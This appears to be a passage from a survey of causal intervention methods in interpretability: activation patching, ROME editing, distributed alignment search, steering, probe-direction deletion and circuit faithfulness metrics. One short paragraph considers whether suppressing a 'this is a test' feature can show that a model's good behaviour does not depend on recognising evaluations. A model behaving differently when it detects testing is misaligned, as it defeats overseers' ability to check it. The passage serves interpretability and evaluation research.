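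The logit difference can also mislead, as the row for 0 shows. A patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer favours either word also moves the difference from −4 to 0, which scores as half of the full recovery. In a real model with tens of thousands of possible words, the probability of the right one would then be close to zero, and looking at the two logits separately would show that only the wrong answer's had changed much. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this check. They trust the logit difference most, but they advise using several scores because computing them takes very little time.

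KL divergence is computed over all possible next words, so it also reflects changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift between two ways of punctuating the sentence. If noising a harmful head makes the model better at the task, the change scores as an improvement on logit difference but as a loss on KL divergence. Logit difference is appropriate for explaining the model's success at the task, and KL divergence for explaining its actual output.

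### What noising and denoising license

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the two directions with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising identifies every component. Denoising the neuron restores the completion. Denoising the head does not, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" with a random word in place of "Peace". The neuron acts as an AND gate on the head's output and the "Peace" embedding, so restoring only one of them is not enough.

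In this circuit, the head carried some of the necessary information and the rest was elsewhere. The common reading of a failed denoising patch is therefore at best half right here. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, gives that reading as "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

A successful denoising patch is also easy to over-interpret, because the patched activation already includes the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which all the relevant differences pass. For example, restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference while the heads that detect the repeated name were still processing the corrupted prompt. This shows that the information about which name to avoid reaches the output through the S-inhibition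 heads. It doesn't show that the detecting heads are unimportant, since the patch supplied their results, or that the name movers are unimportant, since they also did the copying in the corrupted run.

A component is part of the circuit for this pair of prompts if noising it lowers the score. If the score doesn't change, a backup may have taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda expect backups to compensate only partially, so that noising still has a noticeable effect. Rushing and Nanda argue something similar, but the name movers are an exception to both arguments.

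Denoising tends to find too few components, because everything else the task needs must survive the corruption, while noising tends to find too many, because breaking any necessary part is enough to disrupt the task. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with a pair of prompts that differ in one small respect, which keeps most of the circuit working in both runs. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they advise using prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers. Neither kind of experiment supports claims about prompts that researchers didn't test.

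### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one weight matrix in a single MLP layer so that the vector for a subject retrieves a new property, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of one layer on the new fact achieved 99.6%, so the edit's success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues' argument relies more on the edit carrying over to other wordings without changing the model's answers about other subjects.

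If facts are stored where causal tracing locates them, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured what share of the lost probability they could recover by restoring the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and measured how far that answer's probability rose towards 1.

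At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, where editors usually intervene, but edits within that range still worked.

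ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the layer's predictive power may come largely from the failures there, which would leave little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model produce the right answer despite a noisy subject. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in the task with the noisy subject, which copies the conditions of causal tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have been a better policy than choosing the layer by tracing.

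Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact when it processes a prompt, whereas the success of an edit depends on where a change can best override the answer. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Since the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, a strong change in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. This fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store any fact. It also undermines their editing test, because an edit that would have worked in most layers cannot confirm that the fact was in the chosen one.

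Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how misleading a successful edit can be. They repeated an experiment that makes Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, answer questions more truthfully. The experiment adds a fixed vector to each of the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones, as one would expect if the selected heads encode truthfulness.

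Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. With optimised edits, 16 random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the five distinguished true from false answers well. The selected heads' original advantage came from how the experimenters had computed the vectors.

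This objection is stronger against editing than against patching, because an optimised edit can write whatever makes the later layers respond, while a patch can only insert an activation that the component produces on a real input. But it still means that a change in behaviour after intervening in one place is weak evidence of that place's role until someone has tried the same intervention elsewhere.

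*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that causal tracing predicts the best layers to edit in some models but not in others. It studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts. The traced strength of a layer also closely matched the success of editing there in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98). The match was much weaker in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare average profiles over layers, so even the high one is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not predict editing success for individual facts.

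*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) offers a reason for that finding. Most of the facts it examined had the same best layer for editing, whatever they were about, so a measurement that varies from fact to fact can add little. The choice of layer may also matter little in practice. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. Tracing's advantage was larger, 75.0% against 70.9%, on one stricter test of whether the edit generalised.

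### Controls for a successful patch

A patch can change the answer for reasons that reveal little about the mechanism. The code may be wrong, any vector of that size may have the same effect, or the patch may copy over an answer already computed on the other prompt. More careful recent studies run controls for all three.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how models complete patterns of arbitrary words. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB, it repeats the second. Earlier work had found a circuit in which some heads turn the words into variables, induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads fetch the word that the pattern requires. Wessel took the activations of these heads from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with fewer. In Gemma 2-2B, this raised accuracy on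 ABA from 17% to 88% when the prompt had one example, and from 1% to 56% when it had none.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result on ABA, Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch random heads outside the circuit | Any activations from a ten-example prompt would help | Below 1%, against 56% |
| Use a donor with the same rule but other words (induction heads only) | The heads pass on particular words | 69% of the effect of a matched donor |
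| Use a donor with the other rule | The receiving prompt determines the answer | The answer follows the donor's rule |
| Patch the retrieval heads alone | The patch delivers the finished answer | 67%, against 88% (one example); 18%, against 56% (none) |
| Add a random vector of equal length in place of one built from the heads' outputs | Any push of that size would help | 0.5%, against 86% |

Some of the controls are more decisive than others. The random heads and random vectors clearly rule out a general disturbance. The donor with different words shows that induction heads carry the rule itself, because the two prompts have nothing else in common. In Gemma, however, about a third of the effect depends on the words, while in Llama 3.1-8B the two donors worked equally well.

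Wessel cites the retrieval heads as evidence that the patch does not simply inject the answer. This is plausible with no examples. With one example, however, the retrieval heads alone account for 50 of the 71 points gained, so most of the gain could come from copying over an answer already computed in the ten-example run.

The simplest control is to run the patching procedure without replacing any activations, which should reproduce the original output exactly. Rana (2026) used this check in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word after being told not to. The experiment copies activations from a prompt without the ban into the same prompt with it. In the first version of the study, each patch reused a stored state that earlier patches had already altered, which is the kind of error this check is meant to catch. Rana corrected the error and reran every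 experiment.

Rana also reports successes and failures separately. Copying in the activations from the unrestricted prompt raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, and lowered it by up to 0.15 where the model had disobeyed. Averaging over both groups would have hidden much of this difference.

Part of the contrast follows from the design, however. The largest increase came from patching the last layer at the position where the model predicts the next word. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that, so the patched run must give the output of the unrestricted prompt, and the 0.38 is the average difference between the two prompts. It would have been the same whichever layers carried the instruction's effect. The earlier layers are more informative. Patches there had no effect up to layer 17, then small effects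 in opposite directions. Using probability as the score also favours opposite signs, because a word the model has avoided starts near 0 and one it has used starts near 1.

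## Interventions on directions and features inside a layer

The patches described so far overwrite a component's whole activation. If that activation carries several variables, the patch is fat-handed as an intervention on any one of them. Researchers therefore also patch a subspace, which is a set of directions within the activation, and leave the rest alone. The simplest subspace is a single direction, a vector $v$ of length 1. Patching along $v$ from a source input into a base input gives

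$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

The new activation matches the source along $v$ and the base in every direction at right angles to $v$.

### Learning which direction to swap

A variable rarely occupies a single neuron, so researchers have to search for $v$. The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the hypothesis might be that GPT-2 small works out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then outputs the name in the other position. The search for that variable in a given layer has five steps:

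1. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt in which the variable differs, and store the layer's activations.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix $R$, which expresses them in new coordinates.
3. Copy the first $k$ of these coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
4. Derive from the hypothesis what the answer should be after this swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
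5. After training on many pairs, measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros, and $I$ the identity matrix, the swap is

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\bigl[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\bigr].$$

For $k = 1$ this is the earlier formula, with $v$ as the first row of $R$. Researchers originally had to find $k$, the number of coordinates, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns $k$.

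The first two DAS experiments found perfect alignments with variables for simple equality and for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). But the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words, so a perfect score does not show that a variable is the smallest unit the network uses. A measured score also covers only the pairs tested, whereas *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats a perfect score as covering all possible interventions.

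The fourth step is the weak point because it selects for any direction that changes the answer as predicted, whether or not the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

### The right answer by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden coordinates. In a slightly rescaled version of its example, the state on input $x$ is $(2x, 0, x)$, and the output is the second coordinate plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input, so only the third carries the signal.

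Take the source input $x = 1$, with state $(2, 0, 1)$, and the base input $x = 0$, with state $(0, 0, 0)$. Patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The two projections are $\sqrt2$ and 0, so the patched state is

$$(0,0,0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (1, 1, 0).$$

The output is $1 + 0 = 1$, as if the input had changed from 0 to 1, but the third coordinate, through which the signal normally passes, is still 0. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would miss this and conclude that $v$ carries $x$. The patch varied with the input because of a coordinate that doesn't affect the output (Makelov and colleagues call this direction causally disconnected), and it changed the output through a coordinate that never varies with the input (a dormant direction).

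Neither direction has any effect by itself. Patching the first coordinate gives $(2, 0, 0)$, patching the second gives $(0, 0, 0)$, and patching both gives $(2, 0, 0)$ again. The output is 0 in all three cases. Patching one line reproduces the whole effect, but patching the plane that contains the line does not change the output. In real networks, researchers can look for this warning sign by comparing a patch on a direction with a patch on the whole component.

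### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for it in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on anything later.

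The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names, as in "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". John was the giver in both, so the right answer was "Mary" in both cases. A patch that reverses the model's information about the order should therefore make the model answer "John". The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often the answer changed.

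| What the patch swaps | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that does not | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS found in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

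The MLP rows follow the pattern of the toy network. Patching one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation that contains it slightly increases the difference. After the single-direction patch, the MLP's output separated the two name orders strongly along the direction that steers the name movers' attention, but with the opposite sign from before. The patch had therefore put the layer into a state it does not normally reach.

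DAS worked much better in the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads were already known to write this information. Makelov and colleagues confirmed the result with a direction that needed no training on the answers, the gradient of the name movers' attention scores. Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference.

They also connect the effect to fact editing, because a patch along one direction of an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to the layer's weights, the kind of change that ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little.

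### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the toy network can also be described as computing $x - x + x$, where the terms are the contributions to the output from the state's component along $(1,1,0)$, its component along $(1,-1,0)$, and its third coordinate. The patch changes the first term. On this description, the patched direction always carried $x$, but the contribution along $(1,-1,0)$ cancelled it.

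Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer turns one into the other. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating heads contains a pair of pathways that cancel exactly.

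Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect through the later weights and checks whether the rest still works. They applied it to the third coordinate of the original toy network, which everyone agrees is the right direction, and calculated that only 20% of the effect remains. But they kept the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the vector transfers the whole effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy output depends on a single direction, so the test cannot distinguish the right direction from the illusory one in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

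Their objection to the score is stronger. Only 4.2% of answers changed, and they take this to mean that nothing was found, since DAS often reaches much higher accuracies, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. When they repeated the experiment, DAS again reached 4% in the MLP, but 70% in the residual stream. They add that halving a logit difference can be trivial, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the logit difference on these prompts starts out large, so removing almost half of it is a substantial effect. Accuracy, on the other hand, can miss small contributions. In their experiments, no single head in layer 8 scored above about 0%. Yet two of these heads are S-inhibition heads, and leaving out either one lowered the joint score the most.

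On factual recall, they object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Such a direction may do no more than return the source prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This is a good reason not to call the direction a representation of the fact, but the objection does little to weaken the point about editing, because ROME also changes one fact at a time.

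Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. Both sides agree that the MLP direction can influence which name the model outputs. But patching the whole layer had almost no effect, which conflicts with the claim that GPT-2 small normally sends the order of the names through this MLP.

### Patched states that never occur naturally

The patched state $(1, 1, 0)$ never occurs in the toy network without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates usually produces states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the activation at the right-hand edge, $c + (r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of the activation at the top, $c + (0, r)$, gives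 $c + (r, r)$. This point is outside the disc, because its distance from the centre is $r\sqrt2$.

The same happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, if one tries enough pairs. In such a box, every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. Coordinate patching is therefore guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if no coordinate limits the values another can take.

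Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and Boundless DAS. For each method, the distance between the natural and altered distributions was larger than the distance between the natural distribution and itself. They stress that this result alone does not invalidate the methods.

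Whether a patch that creates an unnatural state undermines a conclusion depends on the claim. A change that the next weight matrix cancels is harmless for claims about what the layer passes on, but not for claims about individual weights. A patch can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the patch preserves that sign, even if the new value never occurs together with the rest of the state.

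Their example of a harmful change uses a layer with three hidden units, where a positive total means class A. The third unit is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input makes the total positive, so that difference appears to be what distinguishes them. But in one of the two class B cases, the third unit produces the whole effect. In the other, the effect comes from a unit that also responds to some class A inputs.

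The same patch can have an effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a signal from elsewhere in the network that can push the answer towards a third class. At a strength of 0.8, this signal does nothing in the unpatched network, but after the patch it changes the answer to the third class. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a weaker signal would see only the switch from B to A.

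Their remedy adds a term to the DAS training objective. The term pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, replacing the usual objective with a version of the term that acts only on the learned directions reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes left out of training.

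This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Grant and colleagues concede that smaller deviations can still activate hidden pathways, that they have no general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones, and that they tested the second version only in simple synthetic settings. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. In their three-unit example, the average of the two class A states gives a total of 0, so the network would not classify it as A.

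### Deleting a direction

Researchers also delete directions instead of swapping them. They train a linear probe to read some property from a layer, remove the probe's direction $w$ from the activation,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w,$$

and count a drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the deletion usually does not remove the property. Suppose that a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. After the deletion, $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, performance collapses. If it uses the second, nothing changes. The information was available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

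Jiang tested this on small networks of several architectures, trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the composition of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. In almost every case, a probe refitted after the deletion regained its original accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the task accuracy, but the refitted probe's accuracy was still 100%.

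The proposed replacement is iterative nullspace projection, which deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then runs without the deleted directions. The control deletes a random subspace of the same dimension. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had already used this kind of erasure to test models in 2021, and Jiang adds the matched controls and the check with a refitted probe.

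On the parity and permutation tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. But erasing the whole subspace removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, and erasing the random subspaces removed at most 3.9%.

But the new test often fails its own standard. In seven of those ten combinations, the procedure reached its limit of 100 of the layer's 128 directions before the probes fell to chance. In one recurrent network on the parity task, a new probe was still 86% accurate after the erasure, where chance is 50%, although the network had lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's argument, that loss cannot show that the network needed the parity information, because the information was still there. Even a complete erasure guarantees only that a linear probe can no longer read the information. One trained network lost all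 linearly readable parity information in the layer and still solved the task perfectly well.

Sparse autoencoder features raise the same problem, because an autoencoder may split one concept over several features. Suppressing one of them can leave the concept available through the others. How researchers make the edit also matters. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation as $b + Dz$, where $b$ is a constant, $z$ the feature activations and $D$ the directions they write, and leaves an error $e$. If researchers replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, they also delete $e$, and the result mixes the two effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends adding only the change,

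$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

which preserves the error. The survey counts a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that the feature has a role in the mechanism. Stronger evidence would include tests of alternative pathways.

Suppose a developer suppresses a feature labelled "this is a test" and the model behaves as well as before. This would not show that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, because the model could still recognise them through other features. If the model behaved worse, the developer would need to show that edits of the same size to unrelated features don't have the same effect.

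### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. A successful vector might write a state that the model uses like one it computed itself, or it might only bias the model towards certain answers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this by first constructing a case where the edit does write a state.

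In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. The next state the model wrote matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of equal rank in random directions did so in about 2% of cases. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which could not happen if the edit were a vector that merely favoured one answer.

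They then studied function vectors, a common form of steering. Each prompt contains examples of a task, such as English words paired with their Spanish translations. In a shuffled prompt, the examples have the wrong answers. The function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts. Adding it to the last token's activation in a shuffled prompt often restores the model's performance on the task. If the vector recreates the state the model reaches on a correct prompt, then inserting that state directly should also work, and so should adding a vector of natural size.

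The table shows the improvement in the right answer's score as a share of the improvement from copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
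| Add the vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At their usual strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between activations on the two prompts at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked, but not by recreating the activation that the model reaches on a correct prompt.

The comparison is less harsh than it looks, because the reference, like Rana's last-layer patch, necessarily reproduces the correct prompt's output. After a copy at a single early layer, the later layers still receive information about the wrong examples from the earlier tokens, which may undo the copy's effect. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural state could be spread over several tokens or arise only in later layers. They also tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

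In Llama, vectors of the same length in other directions had almost no positive effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three such vectors in related directions worked at least as well as the function vector, while one in a random direction achieved 17.5%. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the steering vector's particular direction is meaningful.

Other researchers keep steering within the range of natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line through the middle of the loop, and the model's probabilities jump between days that are not neighbours.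 When they moved the activation along a curve fitted to the loop instead, the probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. By their measure, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs than those along the straight line, averaged over days, months, letters and ages.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar problem with straight lines when Llama 3.2 inferred a distribution from a list of random numbers. They tried to shift the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500 by moving its activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. The mean moved, but the predicted numbers became much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its intended value.

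These experiments are good evidence that the curve matters for control, but weaker evidence about how the model calculates the day. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in layer 28 of 32, and each point on their curve lies at or between averages of activations that lead to particular answers. Inserting such a point and getting the corresponding answer shows that the layer carries the answer, but the model could have worked it out in many ways before that layer.

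## Testing a whole circuit: scores, prompts and tasks

A single intervention cannot fully support a proposed circuit. Testing the circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, so every choice that affects a single ablation also affects the circuit's score.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge their circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the components in $C$ work normally and all others are set to their mean activation, and $M$ is the whole model.

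- The circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. Theirs reached 87% of the model's logit difference.
- It is complete if $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so that damaging the circuit and damaging the model have the same result.
- It is minimal if every component $v$ in it matters in some setting, meaning that there is a subset $K$ without $v$ for which $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ differs clearly from $F(C \setminus K)$.

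The overdetermined network $y = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$ shows how faithfulness, minimality and completeness differ. The circuit that contains only $a$ gives the right output and has no unnecessary parts, so it is faithful and minimal. But when $a$ is removed from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs 1, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit with both components meets all three criteria, because each component matters once the other is removed.

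Faithfulness takes one measurement, while Wang and colleagues' other two criteria involve searching over subsets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that avoid this search, but faithfulness remains the score researchers commonly report.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into such a score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, which value to insert, and at which token positions to insert it. They also decide whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of seven earlier studies made the same six choices.

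Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the circuit for the indirect object task. The original test ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with means over prompts with three unrelated names, and it spared each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
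| Insert resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the giver's name comes first | Higher than with the recipient's name first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The difference between ablating heads and ablating connections is the biggest problem for the circuit. When researchers ablate whole heads, the remaining heads can still communicate along connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Ablating connections blocks these routes, so it is the better test of a circuit whose discoverers specified its connections. When researchers ablated connections at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% usually means that the ablation removed something that lowers the logit difference in the intact model.

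Other circuits have extreme scores too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48, and one in a Gemma model with a faithfulness of 0.07. As the circuits grew, the scores approached 1 slowly and unevenly.

### Errors that cancel

An average can be perfect when the circuit is wrong on most prompts. The table gives a hypothetical model and circuit on four prompts.

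| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −100% |
| Average | 1.775 | 1.775 | 281% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives a faithfulness of 100%, although the circuit matches the model on only one prompt, because the errors of −3, 0, +1 and +2 cancel. Averaging the percentages gives 281%, mostly because the model is almost undecided on the third prompt, where its logit difference is 0.1, so even a small error becomes a large percentage. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the real circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model poorly on many single sentences despite its good average.

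The circuit fails in another way on the fourth prompt, where it answers correctly and the model does not. This raises the circuit's logit difference and can make up for a shortfall elsewhere. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checks for this pattern by testing whether a circuit chooses the same name as GPT-2 small, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The table below gives results for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The faithfulness scores in the table also subtract the logit difference that remains with an empty circuit.

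| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce about half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduces far fewer because it gives the right name on most prompts where the model fails. It explains how GPT-2 small can solve the task, but not why the model sometimes fails. With resampling, the circuit reproduces more of the errors, but it also agrees less often with the model's correct answers, so part of the gain probably comes from the circuit's choices becoming more random.

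The model tends to make errors when it is nearly undecided, and a slightly inaccurate circuit can easily flip such a choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence. The gap shrank or disappeared on some multiple-choice science questions but persisted in every test on the indirect object task.

They also searched for the missing parts of the circuit and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The extension did better than random extensions of the same size and than simply biasing the output. But the model made errors on only 225 of the prompts, so the larger circuit matched about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer correct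 answers. This is good evidence that the added heads contribute to the mistakes, and weaker evidence that the larger circuit is a better overall copy of the model.

### A poor measurement or a different question

When a circuit's score changes with the method, the measurement may be arbitrary and so not worth trusting, or each setting may measure something different. Miller and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their best evidence comes from a small transformer that a compiler built from a known program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x".

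One attention head in this network reads the input only to learn which position it is at. Position information is the same for every text of the same length, so resampling the head's connection to the input changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods included this connection in the correct circuit and marked the methods down for missing it, even though they searched by resampling. When Miller and colleagues made all three methods search over connections and scored them against the connections that matter under resampling, each recovered the circuit perfectly. Neither version of the circuit is wrong, since they differ only on whether finding the position is part of the task.

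The same interpretation applies to the choice between zero and mean ablation for the indirect object task. Prompts with three unrelated names still call for a name, so mean activations over those prompts preserve whatever tells the model to output one. Miller and colleagues say that a researcher who wants the circuit to include that mechanism should use zero ablation instead.

Other differences look like measurement error. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. The original test used seven sentences per template, and their mean is of interest only as an estimate of the mean over all such sentences, which a sample that small estimates poorly. The enormous percentages on single prompts come from dividing by numbers near zero.

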